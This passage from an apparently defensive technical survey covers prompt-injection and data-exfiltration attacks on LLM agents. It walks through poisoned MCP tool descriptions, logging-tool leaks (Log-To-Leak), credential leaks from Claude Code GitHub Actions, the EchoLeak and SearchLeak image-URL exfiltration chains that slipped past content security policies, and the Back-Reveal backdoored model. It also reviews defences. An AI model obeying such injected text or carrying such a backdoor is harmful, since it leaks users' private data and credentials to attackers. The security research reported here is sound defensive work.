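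Agents almost never refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in less than 3% of cases. Most attacks that failed did so because the agent ignored the malicious text and continued with the task. This is less reassuring than a refusal, since the user gets no warning that an installed tool is malicious. When Wang and colleagues added a stock attention-grabbing phrase to the descriptions, the success rate for changed arguments on Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 47.7% to 6.4%, the one sign that an agent recognized the attack. Across all models, however, such phrases raised the average success rate slightly.

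In a side experiment, Wang and colleagues took malicious text from InjecAgent, an earlier benchmark that puts injections into tool results, and moved it into tool descriptions. With reasoning on, the moved text succeeded against Qwen3-8B 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for text written for descriptions. They think injections work better in tool results because these are the most recent thing in the context, while a description is one static entry among many. Invariant Labs had proposed that descriptions have the advantage. Both groups found that text moved from one place to the other needed rewriting, so neither experiment shows which place is more dangerous when an attacker writes specifically for it.

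### Whether more capable models are more vulnerable

Both papers conclude that more capable models tend to be more vulnerable, and both explain this by better instruction-following. Their own tables support only part of the claim. The cleanest comparison is within the Qwen3 family, where Wang and colleagues tested four sizes with reasoning on and off. (Reasoning here means that the model writes out intermediate steps before it acts.)

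| Qwen3 model, by number of parameters | Success rate, reasoning off | Success rate, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 14.0% | 41.8% |
| 14 billion | 5.1% | 27.1% |
| 32 billion | 23.7% | 58.5% |
| 235 billion | 17.2% | 50.6% |

Reasoning raised the success rate by 22 to 35 percentage points at every model size. Vulnerability did not rise or fall steadily with size. With and without reasoning, the 14-billion-parameter model was less vulnerable than the 8-billion one, and the largest model was less vulnerable than the 32-billion one.

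Jia and colleagues' results show no clearer pattern. GPT-5-mini chose the malicious tool more often than the more capable GPT-5.1 when the target was the user's request, but less often when it was the tool list. Qwen-3.5-9B had the highest selection rates of the six new models for requests and histories, but it is also the most closely related to the model used in training, which could explain the result just as well.

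The weakest models are probably harder to exploit through tool calls because they can hardly use tools. In a test with no attack, Llama-3-8B-Instruct picked the correct tool only 18% of the time, compared with 58% for Qwen-3.5-9B. Once a model is competent, its developer's training against injection may matter more than further gains in capability.

*How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a Google test similar to ContextLeak. The injection has to extract sensitive details from conversations that the attacker has never seen. SecurityWeek reported that in an email scenario, one automated attack succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5. The newer model was more capable and less vulnerable, but the attack's success rate was still high by any practical standard.

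Anthropic's 2026 models continue the trend. In coding tests where the attacker could adapt to the model, injections succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% against the earlier Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. Anthropic also reported that Claude Mythos 5, the counterpart of Fable 5, had the best result so far on an injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, but it scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use safety tests. Anthropic found Sonnet 5 more robust to injection than Sonnet 4.6, so the 22% from Claude Code may overstate the risk with Sonnet 5.

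*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reported in October that, in OpenAI's results, GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% for robustness against direct injections and 97.13% against indirect ones. The second score implies about one failure in 35, and an outsider who wants a user's data has to use indirect injection. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) describes the same gap in an earlier model, with attacks succeeding more often when the injection arrived through tools and external content.

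These Anthropic and OpenAI figures predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. For Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, the security company PromptArmor runs a benchmark of long business tasks in which data exfiltration is one of the attacker's goals. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* describes it as the only known benchmark with any successful attack on that model. If this is correct, Gemini 4 Carbon withstood the other known tests but is not immune. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in showing that the model is not immune.

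Greater capability brings greater vulnerability in some models whose developers did little to counter it, and in Qwen3's reasoning mode. This is not a general rule, since the newest models measured are both the most capable and among the hardest to attack with prompt injection. Nearly all of the evidence for this comes from the developers' own tests.

### Models fine-tuned to resist injection

Jia and colleagues also tested three published defences that retrain a model to tell trusted instructions from untrusted content: StruQ, SecAlign and a later variant, Meta-SecAlign. All three retrained models started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The researchers measured how often each model chose the malicious tool and, in runs without an attack, how well it used ordinary tools.

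| Model | Selection rate: request | Selection rate: history | Selection rate: tool list | Correct tool, no attack | Argument quality (1–10), no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 3.55 |
| StruQ | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 2.83 |
| SecAlign | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 2.57 |
| Meta-SecAlign | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 3.30 |

StruQ and SecAlign cut the selection rate by roughly three-quarters or more. Both models also got worse at ordinary tool use, which Jia and colleagues conclude is the main reason they resist the attack. Meta-SecAlign kept more of its ability to fill in arguments but gave almost no protection.

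That conclusion is stronger than the numbers justify. The share of correct tool choices fell only from 0.18 to 0.15 with one defense and 0.17 with the other, and on a set of 200 users a drop of 0.03 is six users. Argument quality, which GPT-4o graded, fell by a fifth under StruQ and by somewhat more under SecAlign. These losses are much smaller than the fall in malicious selections. The greater problem is that the base model picks the right tool less than one time in five. It has little ability left to lose, so the experiment can't show how much the same training would harm a competent agent.

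Google DeepMind (2025) fine-tuned Gemini on realistic scenarios with injections aimed at sensitive information, and reported a lower attack success rate without a significant effect on normal tasks. The company was assessing its own model, and the injections were in data that the agent retrieved. Training a model to resist injections in tool descriptions is harder, because the model has to follow much of a description to use the tool. The descriptions in ContextLeak also contain no overt command that a model could learn to ignore, which is one reason detectors missed nearly all of them.

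### Comparing rates across studies

The figures 92%, 36.5%, 22% and 0.41% can't be used to rank models or show a trend over time, because they are defined differently. Suppose an agent calls a malicious tool and copies the whole conversation into the arguments. Jia and colleagues would count this as a selection with a perfect score. In *MCPTox*, Wang and colleagues would count it as a failed attack, because they consider calling the poisoned tool directly less stealthy than calling a legitimate one. Direct calls to the poisoned tool made up 18.9% of their failures. *MCPTox* may therefore understate how often agents would give data to a tool that collects it through its own parameters. Its successes also include harms other than leaks, so its rates are not leak rates.

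The denominators differ too. Wang and colleagues divide by valid outputs only, which excludes runs with unusable output. Jia and colleagues calculate similarity only over users for whom the attack had succeeded at the first step.

The same attack can produce very different results in different tests. Tree of Attacks with Pruning, an automated method, succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 in Google's email scenario. Jia and colleagues adapted it, along with other older attacks, to a setting where the malicious tool had to compete with legitimate ones. There, Qwen-3-8B selected the malicious tool between 10% and 20% of the time. Because the tests differed, these results don't show that Qwen-3-8B is safer than Gemini 2.0.

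The number of attempts and the type of environment matter as much as the model. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's finding that none of 200 attack attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model controlled a graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, eight would have been enough to reach 79%. The attempts were evidently not independent, so a persistent attacker's chance of success can't be calculated from the single-attempt rate.

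## Leaks through logging tools and shared logs

A log is a plausible place for private data to go. Logs normally contain the whole exchange, so a call that copies the request, the t
results and the answer doesn't look excessive. Logging is also routine. *Tools* (2025), the tool-call section of the Model Context Protocol specification, recommends that clients log tool usage for audit. And because the log entry is written after the work is done, it need not interfere with the user's task.

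A legitimate audit log rarely needs the model's help, because the host can record every call and result itself. MCP also has a built-in logging feature, which the Agentic AI Foundation describes as sending messages from the server to the client. A tool that has the agent log a conversation sends data the other way, to the server's operator. The protocol version released on 28 July (Model Context Protocol, 2026) deprecates the built-in feature but doesn't affect logging tools, which are ordinary tools with "log" in their names.

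### One extra call

Hu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Log-To-Leak*, measured how often a poisoned description can make an agent call such a tool. The attacker runs a third-party MCP server that the user has enabled alongside the one needed for the task. It offers a logging tool, and the description of another tool on the same server directs the agent to use it. Hu and colleagues write a normal run as

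A(q) = ⟨t⁽¹⁾, t⁽²⁾, …, t⁽ᵏ⁾, r_A⟩

where q is the user's query, t⁽¹⁾ to t⁽ᵏ⁾ are the legitimate tool calls and r_A is the agent's answer. The attack aims to turn this into

A_inject(q) = ⟨t⁽¹⁾, t⁽²⁾, …, t⁽ᵏ⁾, t_log, r_A⟩

The legitimate calls stay in place, and the logging call t_log comes between the last of them and the answer. Its intended contents are

S = ⟨q, s⁽ᵏ⁾, o⁽ᵏ⁾, r_A⟩

These four fields are the user's query, the name of the MCP server that handled the last legitimate call, that server's response, and the answer the agent is about to give.

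Suppose a user asks about a disputed PayPal payment. The PayPal server returns the record to the agent. The attacker's server has no connection to PayPal, but when the agent calls the logging tool, it sends the attacker the question, the record and its explanation of the record. The record, o⁽ᵏ⁾, is another tool's result, which Jia and colleagues' tests did not cover. Unlike the malicious tool in their tests, the logging tool also doesn't have to compete with legitimate tools for the user's task.

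The attack works only if the user or a developer has enabled the attacker's server, the host shows the server's tool descriptions to the model, and the host lets the logging call run without separate authorisation. A server listed in a directory can still be malicious. Anthropic, for example, reviews connectors before listing them but does not security-audit any MCP server. Hosts normally show tool descriptions to the model as part of tool use, so the change a host's developer can most easily make is to require separate authorisation for logging calls.

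### How often agents made the call

The test had 555 queries. GPT-4o wrote 480 of them, split evenly among the servers for GitHub, PayPal and the mapping service Mapbox. The other 75 came from MCP-Universe, a public benchmark, and used Playwright, which controls a browser, and YFinance, which supplies market data. For each pair of model and server, Hu and colleagues ran the queries without an attack and then with five versions of the poisoned description, and averaged the results across the five versions.

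A run counted as a success only if the logging call was the last one before the answer. Accuracy, measured for successful runs, was the share of the four fields that the agent logged correctly. The query and the server's name had to match exactly, and the two responses had to score above 0.75 on a measure of shared wording.

| Server | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
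| GitHub | 62.64% (94.80%) | 100% (93.51%) | 99.51% (85.96%) | 84.89% (94.14%) |
| Mapbox | 77.05% (87.20%) | 100% (95.64%) | 99.86% (76.55%) | 86.56% (80.17%) |
| PayPal | 85.99% (88.96%) | 100% (94.56%) | 96.19% (79.53%) | 95.23% (90.48%) |
| YFinance | 84.01% (81.61%) | 0% (none) | 99.46% (78.01%) | 89.58% (88.75%) |
| Playwright | 78.74% (83.45%) | 0% (none) | 100% (80.84%) | 93.51% (91.22%) |

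*Success rate, with the accuracy of the logged fields in brackets.*

In the 18 pairs where the model could use the server's tools, the success rate ranged from 62.64% to 100% and the accuracy from 76.55% to 95.64%. A high success rate did not always come with an accurate log. Claude Sonnet 4 made the logging call in nearly every Mapbox run but got only about three in four fields right. GPT-4o made the call much less often on GitHub, but copied almost everything when it did. Multiplying the success rate by the accuracy gives the share of all targeted fields that reached the log correctly, which is about 76% for Claude on Mapbox and 59% for GPT-4o on GitHub. Neither the success rate nor the accuracy measures harm, since a public stock price counts as much as a customer's payment record.

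GPT-5 scored zero on YFinance and Playwright because it wrote its tool calls in an invalid format. It completed none of the tasks on those two servers, with or without the attack, so the zeros are not evidence of resistance. On the three servers where GPT-5 could use the tools, it made the logging call every time. Averaging all five servers gives GPT-5 60%, the lowest of the four models, although it was the most compliant on the servers where it worked.

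How much the exact wording of the injection mattered depended on the model. With Claude Sonnet 4, a plainer version that Hu and colleagues used for comparison succeeded at least 98.9% of the time on every server. With GPT-4o, wording made a large difference. Two older injection methods, adapted to the GitHub test, succeeded less than 5% of the time, but when they did, more than 85% of the fields were accurate. As in Jia and colleagues' tests, the hard part is getting the agent to make the call, so a defence that waits to see what the agent writes acts when the data is already close to leaking.

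These rates are far above the 22% that Jia and colleagues measured for Claude Code, but the tests have little in common. Here the description ordered the agent to make the call, and there was no permission check. All four models are also well behind current ones. Hu and colleagues did reproduce the attack in two real products, Cursor with GPT-5.1 and Claude Desktop with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They tried one configuration of each, so this shows that the attack is possible outside a test harness but not how often it would work.

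### Whether the user would notice

In 16 of the 18 working pairs, the attack changed the share of tasks completed by at most 6.63 percentage points, and the largest of those changes was an increase. The two exceptions both involved GPT-5, whose completion rate fell from 72.1% to 50.6% on GitHub and from 51.0% to 32.6% on Mapbox, so the attack caused roughly one task in five to fail. Many users would notice that something was wrong, though on Mapbox, where about half the tasks failed even without the attack, they might not suspect one.

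The small changes on YFinance and Playwright are weaker evidence that a leak can leave the task intact. The three models that could use these servers completed only 11% to 22% of the tasks without an attack, so there was little for an injection to disrupt. The other three servers provide better evidence, especially PayPal, where every model completed at least three-quarters of its tasks and none lost more than 2.4 points.

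Token use, which determines the bill, is an inconsistent signal. It rose in 13 of the 18 pairs, and for Claude Sonnet 4 on YFinance it nearly doubled, from 51,100 tokens to 95,300. But it fell for GPT-5 on all three servers the model could use, partly because the agent finished fewer tasks.

### Logs that outsiders can read

An attacker doesn't need a logging tool if the victim's own log is public. This can happen on GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs in response to events in a code repository, such as a person opening an issue. Developers increasingly use AI agents in these jobs to sort issues or review code. On a public repository, outsiders can write the issues that the agent reads, and they can often read the run's log too. Viewing the log requires a GitHub account, according to GitHub's *Using workflow run logs*, but an account is easy to get. The temporary machine that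 runs the job, called a runner, may hold passwords and access keys.

On 5 June, Microsoft (2026) disclosed a flaw in Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action. In a laboratory test, its researchers placed a prompt injection in the kind of content outsiders can submit. The agent then revealed the workflow's Anthropic API key, which gives access to Claude at the owner's expense. Microsoft warned that other credentials available to the runner could also have been exposed, but it reports obtaining only the API key.

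Anthropic had anticipated part of the problem, and commands from the agent's Bash tool could run in a sandbox with the secrets removed. But the agent's Read tool, which opens files, ran in the agent's main process, outside the sandbox. It could therefore open a system file listing that process's environment variables, where the workflow had stored the key.

From there the key could leak through a web request, a comment on an issue, or, if the repository's owner had switched on full output, the Action's log. Microsoft's test also got past two safeguards: the model's tendency to refuse to print a credential and GitHub's automatic redaction. GitHub warns that redaction of secrets in workflow logs is "not guaranteed", because a secret can change form before it reaches the log.

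Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April, and on 5 May Anthropic released Claude Code 2.1.128, in which the Read tool refuses to open some sensitive system files. This stopped the agent from getting the key that way, but it did not prevent prompt injection or block the channels through which data could be sent out. Microsoft had seen injection attempts in public repositories that used AI workflows from several vendors, but it does not report any theft of a key through this flaw outside its laboratory.

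The same product had an earlier problem with its task summaries, which the Action posted by default on the run's page, where the public could read them. RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, reported in *Poisoning Claude Code* (2026) that an outsider could induce the agent to include the workflow's GitHub token in a summary. Many repositories had inherited the weakness from an example configuration that Anthropic supplied. RyotaK notified Anthropic in January 2026, and Anthropic turned the summaries off by default.

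In April, SecurityWeek covered a similar demonstration against Claude Code Security Review, in which the agent could reveal credentials either in a security finding or in the Actions log. Findings are the product's normal output, so switching off the log would not have stopped the agent from leaking credentials through them. These were all demonstrations by researchers, but RyotaK notes that someone exploited a similar misconfiguration in the workflows of Cline, another coding agent, in February. RyotaK gives no details of how any data left.

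### Taking the decision away from the model

Both kinds of leak depend on the model deciding what to record and where. It is better for the host program to decide, because the attacker's text cannot directly control the host's code. The MCP specification leaves this to the host's developer. *Governed MCP* (2026) points out that it does not require a host to run a safety check before calling a tool. Its authorisation rules cover access to servers but, according to *AGENTCAP* (2026), do not standardise checks on the purpose of an individual call or the origin of its arguments. A logging call can pass these rules easily because the client already has permission to use the server.

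Telling a model which tools it may use does not reliably stop it from choosing others. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) tested three models on 200 tasks in which the agent was not permitted to use the most relevant tool. With no guidance, the models chose a forbidden tool in 48% to 68.5% of cases. With a prompt that listed the permitted tools and forbade all others, they still did so in up to 37% of cases. A proxy between the agent and the tools reduced the rate to zero and added less than two milliseconds per request.

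That zero follows from the design, since the proxy hides forbidden tools from the model and blocks calls to them. The protection depends on a correct list of allowed tools, and a user who has enabled the attacker's server may have included its logging tool.

*ToolFence* (2026) argues that a list of permitted tools is too coarse, because permission to use a payment tool should not let the model pay any recipient. The host keeps a reviewed record of each tool's identity, parameters and effects, separate from the third-party descriptions that the agent reads. A separate model call determines what the user's request permits. It sees only the request and the host's own tool definitions, so a poisoned description can't influence it. In the PayPal example, a host built this way would have no basis for authorising a logging call to another company, because the user asked only about a payment.

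Hu and colleagues also conclude that a server may describe its tool, but that the description should not be able to authorise an unrelated disclosure. They suggest that hosts allow only the calls a task requires, check arguments for data that came from another server, and ask the user to confirm secondary calls that resemble logging. They did not test these controls, so the support for them comes from how the attack works and from the poor results of the prompt-based and detection-based defences they did test.

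User confirmation looks the weakest of the three. In its manual mode, Anthropic's Claude Code needs the user's approval before it edits files or runs commands, and the user can approve an action once or permanently. If a host offers the same choice for a logging tool, a user who sees the request at the end of every task will probably choose permanent approval, which would authorise every later leak. It would be safer for the host to refuse logging calls by default and do the logging itself.

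GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a system along these lines that GitHub has built for agents that run on GitHub Actions. A firewall, a proxy for model requests and a gateway for MCP servers keep the logs. The agent runs in its own container and is meant to hold no secrets, because the proxy has the key for the model and the gateway has the credentials for the servers. If Microsoft's test workflow had been built this way, the API key would not have been in the agent's environment. The agent also can't write to the repository directly. Its proposed comments and code changes wait until it has finished, and then ordinary code discards any type of change that the workflow's author did not allow, limits the number of changes and removes secrets from the text.

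GitHub acknowledges that keeping secrets from a coding agent involves a tradeoff. The agent needs broad access to compilers, scripts and the repository's files, but some of the secrets are on the same machine. GitHub's compromise is to give the agent a read-only view of the machine's files with selected locations blanked out. Someone has to choose those locations correctly, much as Anthropic had to choose which system files to block.

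Redaction is most useful for credentials, because software can compare a log with a list of known secrets. It is much less useful for the fields in *Log-To-Leak*. A question about a payment dispute is ordinary language, and no filter can reliably tell which sentences are private. To protect this kind of data, the host has to limit who can read the log or record less. Recording only the name, time and order of each call would be enough to expose an extra logging call at the end of a task, but without the arguments, investigators will have a harder time finding out what the attacker received.

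## Leaks through web addresses and search queries

An agent with no logging tool and no permission to send messages can still leak data if a program requests a web address that the agent wrote, because the request can carry the data to the server.

### What a request discloses

A web address usually contains more than the name of a site:

site name (which server to contact) → path (which page) → query (details for that page to use)

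The server receives the path and query with the request, and OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) notes that websites commonly record requested addresses in their logs. This is usually harmless. OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links* gives the example of a link to a car search service that includes the user's city. The link helps the user find a car but also reveals to the service that they live in London. If an injection makes the agent put a customer's name or an access key in the address instead, the attacker only has to read the server's log to get it, even if the page doesn't exist.

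The agent may request the address itself with a tool that opens web pages, making the address an ordinary tool-call argument. The user's browser may also request it, because a chat window that displays images fetches each one from the address given in the answer. Many messaging apps also fetch a linked page as soon as the link appears, to show a preview. Willison (2024) described this risk for chatbots in Slack, and PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* found that OpenClaw, an agent often used through chat apps, was exposed in its default Telegram configuration. None of these requests looks like sending data, so an administrator who gives an agent "read-only" web access may not realise that it can also send data.

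*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an agent would make such a request. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and had private data in its context. The user asked it to summarize a web page that contained an injection. The agent contacted the researchers' collecting server in 423 of 480 such runs (88%) and in none of 120 runs with clean pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the final answer looked harmless, so a safety test that examined only answers would have missed nearly all of them.

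Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the test favoured the attacker. The system prompt contained little besides the format for tool calls, and the model was already old.

In half of the runs, the injection told the agent to spread the secret over several requests. The agent contacted the server in 77% of these runs, compared with 99% when told to send everything at once. Lan and colleagues also report that the split data was harder to spot, but those figures are unreliable. They found sensitive data in the first request in 26% of runs, but in the first three requests in only 16%. By their own definition, the second figure can't be lower than the first.

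### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions about a user's work by searching their mailbox, files, internal sites and Teams chats. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how researchers at Aim Labs made it leak that material to an outsider who had only sent the user an email.

The email contained an injection and could sit unread in the inbox. When the user later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email as one of its sources. The injection then led Copilot to include an image in its answer whose address contained private data. The browser requested the image automatically, so the attack was "zero-click" in the sense that the user didn't have to click anything, although they did have to ask Copilot a question that brought up the email.

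The attack could expose anything in Copilot's context. According to Ravia, this included the chat history, whatever Copilot had retrieved from the organisation's mail and documents, and details loaded in advance, such as the user's name.

Microsoft had several safeguards against this. A classifier meant to detect injections missed the email, and Ravia blames a shortage of realistic examples for training such classifiers. Copilot also removed outside links and images from its answers, but the filter did not recognise every way of writing them. The last safeguard was a content security policy, which gives the browser a list of sites from which a page may load images. The attacker's server was not on the list, but a Microsoft Teams service that fetched outside addresses on request was. The browser therefore contacted that service, which contacted the attacker's server. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and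 Gujral also describe the attack as a chain of several bypasses.

Aim Labs reported the EchoLeak flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft completed the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The researchers published their findings on 11 June. The flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it in the wild and that users didn't need to do anything, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

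Ravia's claim that EchoLeak was the first of its kind is disputable. Johann Rehberger had reported a zero-click leak in ChatGPT to OpenAI in early 2023, according to *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* on his blog, Embrace The Red. Ravia also claims, more narrowly, that earlier attacks either needed the user to direct the chatbot to a malicious source or could take only limited data. Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of earlier attacks and another case of the lethal trifecta.

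### SearchLeak

A year later, the data security company Varonis found a similar leak in the search feature of Copilot's enterprise version. *SearchLeak* (15 June 2026) describes an attack that needed one click on a genuine Microsoft link. The link contained a search request, and Copilot treated its text as instructions. Copilot then searched the victim's mailbox and put the title of an email into the address of an image. Email titles sometimes contain login codes. The same method exposed calendar entries and company documents.

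Microsoft's software converted images in a finished answer to plain text, but the browser displayed the answer while Copilot was still writing it and requested the image before the conversion took place. The content security policy again allowed only listed sites. This time the request went through Bing, a listed site with a feature that fetches an image from any address it receives.

Microsoft patched the flaw and rated it critical. Its numerical severity scores were lower, at 6.5 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). Varonis doesn't report any victims.

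EchoLeak and SearchLeak used different Microsoft services in the same role, so fixing one service did not remove the underlying weakness. Researchers are still finding leaks in Copilot. On 5 December, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported three similar methods, together named ReLeak.

### Blocking remote images

The simplest defence is to stop the chat window from loading any external images. Microsoft did this in Bing Chat in May 2023, after Rehberger reported the problem there. A complete block would have stopped the final version of EchoLeak, as well as SearchLeak. Users of a workplace assistant would lose little, because they rarely need pictures from unknown websites.

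The block has to take effect before the browser displays anything. Both Copilot attacks got past filters meant to clean up the model's text. One filter missed some notation, and the other ran too late. Varonis recommends treating an answer as untrusted while it is still streaming.

When images are blocked, data can still leak through links that someone clicks and through previews in messaging apps. Aim Labs' first version of EchoLeak used a link and needed only one click. Previews have their own settings, so blocking images does not affect them. Slack lets developers turn off previews for the messages their apps post, and OpenClaw has a similar option for Telegram. PromptArmor reports that data no longer left through previews once the OpenClaw option was off. However, the company that runs the messaging app often did not build the agent, and each side may assume that the other has dealt with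 the problem.

An agent's own tools can also leak data. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes an attack on Rovo, an AI assistant for Atlassian's workplace software. Rovo loaded outside images, but the main attack used its tool for opening web pages, which accepted any address the agent had written. A hidden injection in an uploaded file made the agent send project tickets and internal documents to PromptArmor's test site. This worked even when the organisation had switched off web search, because that setting didn't disable the page-opening tool. PromptArmor told Atlassian on 23 May and published its findings more than two months later, when Rovo was still vulnerable. In August, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* that Atlassian had fixed a separate Rovo flaw, exploitable through a malicious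 link.

### Allowing only listed domains

An allowlist is a list of the domains, or site names, that a program may contact. Software outside the model checks every request against it.

Lan and colleagues compared an allowlist with instructions to the model, using 30 runs for each defence. Without a defence, the agent leaked data in every run. A warning in the system prompt not to follow instructions from web pages reduced the leak rate to 67%. Marking web content as untrusted made no difference on its own, but combining it with the warning reduced the rate to 57%. With an allowlist, the agent still tried to contact the attacker in every run, but the software blocked every attempt.

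That result was predictable, because the researchers chose an attacker's domain that was clearly outside the list. Real attackers can look for a way to send data through a listed domain. Some trusted sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a check that examines only the first address may approve a request that ends at the attacker's server. Checking every step of a redirect fixes this, but it does not help when the trusted site fetches the outside address itself, as Teams and Bing did, because the browser is never redirected. Varonis therefore advises companies to treat any listed domain that fetches user-supplied addresses as a possible route for leaking data.

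Other trusted domains accept content from anyone. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* describes an attack that sent the stolen conversation history to a storage account on Microsoft's Azure cloud. That domain hosts millions of legitimate files, but any customer can rent space there and read the requests sent to that space. ChatGPT's link check at the time let the request through. If a company allows the whole domain because it stores its own files there, it also allows requests to every other customer's account, so it should allow only its own. The same applies to code-hosting sites, shared documents and web forms.

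A short list of allowed servers suits an agent with a narrow job. An assistant that checks supplier invoices may need only three or four servers, and the company can examine each one. But a research agent needs to open pages that nobody can list in advance. OpenAI adds that strict lists produce frequent warnings, which can train users to click through them without thinking.

### Fetching only addresses already known to be public

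OpenAI checks the whole address instead of just the domain. It maintains an index of public web addresses, collected by a crawler that has no access to users' conversations or accounts. When ChatGPT is about to load an address automatically, the system looks for an exact match in the index. If there is one, the page or image loads. Otherwise, the system prompts the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

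The reasoning is that an address already public independently of the conversation cannot have been built from the user's data. The check also catches leaks that an allowlist would miss. In EchoLeak and SearchLeak, the request went to a trusted Microsoft domain, but the full address contained data from the victim's files or mail. A crawler would almost certainly never have seen that address, so this check would have flagged it.

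Rehberger calls the check a significant improvement but not a complete solution. An agent can still reveal something by which known addresses it opens. If an injection can direct it to any one of N public pages on the attacker's site, the choice conveys at most

log₂ N bits

An agent choosing one of 1,000 pages to request can leak about 10 bits per request, whereas an unrestricted address can contain whole paragraphs. Stealing a long document this way would take many requests, but one is enough to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient's file mentions a particular diagnosis. Rehberger suggests caching pages or refusing to open the same address twice in a session. Either would make repeated signals harder to send, though some leakage would remain.

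The check also depends on users when an address is new. Many legitimate addresses are new, including the car search with the user's city filled in. Some site owners ask OpenAI not to catalogue their sites, and ChatGPT then prompts users to confirm every link to those sites. These prompts can cause the same warning fatigue that OpenAI cites as a problem with allowlists, although probably less often.

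Rehberger also worries that some products may not use the check. OpenAI introduced an earlier version in December 2023, but its macOS and iOS apps lacked it for a time. The check also does not prevent the injection itself, so email and third-party tools need separate controls.

### Search queries

Search queries are harder to control than web addresses because a useful query is usually new, so it often can't be checked against an index. It also normally contains something from the conversation. A patient who asks an agent about a drug interaction expects it to search for the names of the drugs, but the query could also include the patient's name and employer, which the search doesn't need.

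OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* states that the company's link protection, Safe Url, also covers searches and page visits by its research agent, Deep Research. Safe Url is designed to detect when information from the conversation would go to a third party. It then either shows the user that information and asks for approval, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way. Judging a search is harder than matching an address, because a query is meant to disclose some information.

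The risk also depends on who receives the query. A large search engine is unlikely to be working with the attacker, so a query that stays there may do little harm. But many agents have retrieval tools that send queries to specialised databases or documentation sites, and an attacker can run one of those.

### Back-Reveal

In all the attacks so far in this section, the agent receives malicious text from outside. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) describes Back-Reveal, an attack that needs no such text. It uses a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour trained into a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The backdoored model behaves normally until a conversation meets certain conditions.

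The attacker publishes a modified open model as a specialised assistant for a profession or hobby. A user downloads it and connects it to two common kinds of tool, one that reads stored information about the user and one that retrieves material from the web. When the backdoor activates, the agent reads the stored information and encodes it in what looks like a routine retrieval request to the attacker's server. The server returns useful material, so the user gets a normal answer.

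Zhang and Pei used synthetic user data to test modified versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-Nemo (12 billion parameters) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in three settings: livestreaming, care for people with Alzheimer's disease, and AI education. They counted the backdoor as activated when the model called the memory tool and then wrote a request to the attacker's server. This happened in 94.3% to 98.8% of the conversations meant to trigger it, and in 0.1% to 1.2% of 5,000 general requests. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, fell by 0.9%, so a user comparing the model with the original would be unlikely to notice a difference.

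The attacker's server can also choose its replies so that the agent asks the user for more personal details. Zhang and Pei estimate that a fully cooperative user would lose about 7.8 of 10 profile details over five turns. The estimate falls to 2.6 if there is only a 50% chance at each turn that the user stays engaged and the backdoor remains active. They describe 7.8 as an upper bound, and neither figure was measured directly. The formula printed in the paper gives at most about 6.5 details for the cooperative user, so the estimates are rough at best.

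Defences that screen incoming text can't find the backdoor because the instruction to steal data is in the model's weights, and the user's question is genuine. Zhang and Pei tested seven rerankers, which sort retrieved material by relevance, and two security filters, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard. When the attacker's server returned only relevant information, at least 98.8% of its replies got through. These replies were harmless, and the private data had already left in the request before they arrived. Even replies written to draw out more details got through 87% of the time with NeMo Guardrails and 81% with LLM Guard.

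For the same reason, removing untrusted web pages and emails from the agent's context does not help, and neither does training a model to ignore injected instructions if someone else adds a backdoor afterwards. A buyer could test the model before using it, but would have to examine its outgoing requests as well as its answers. If the backdoor activates accidentally on 0.1% of general questions, a thousand of them would produce one suspicious request on average.

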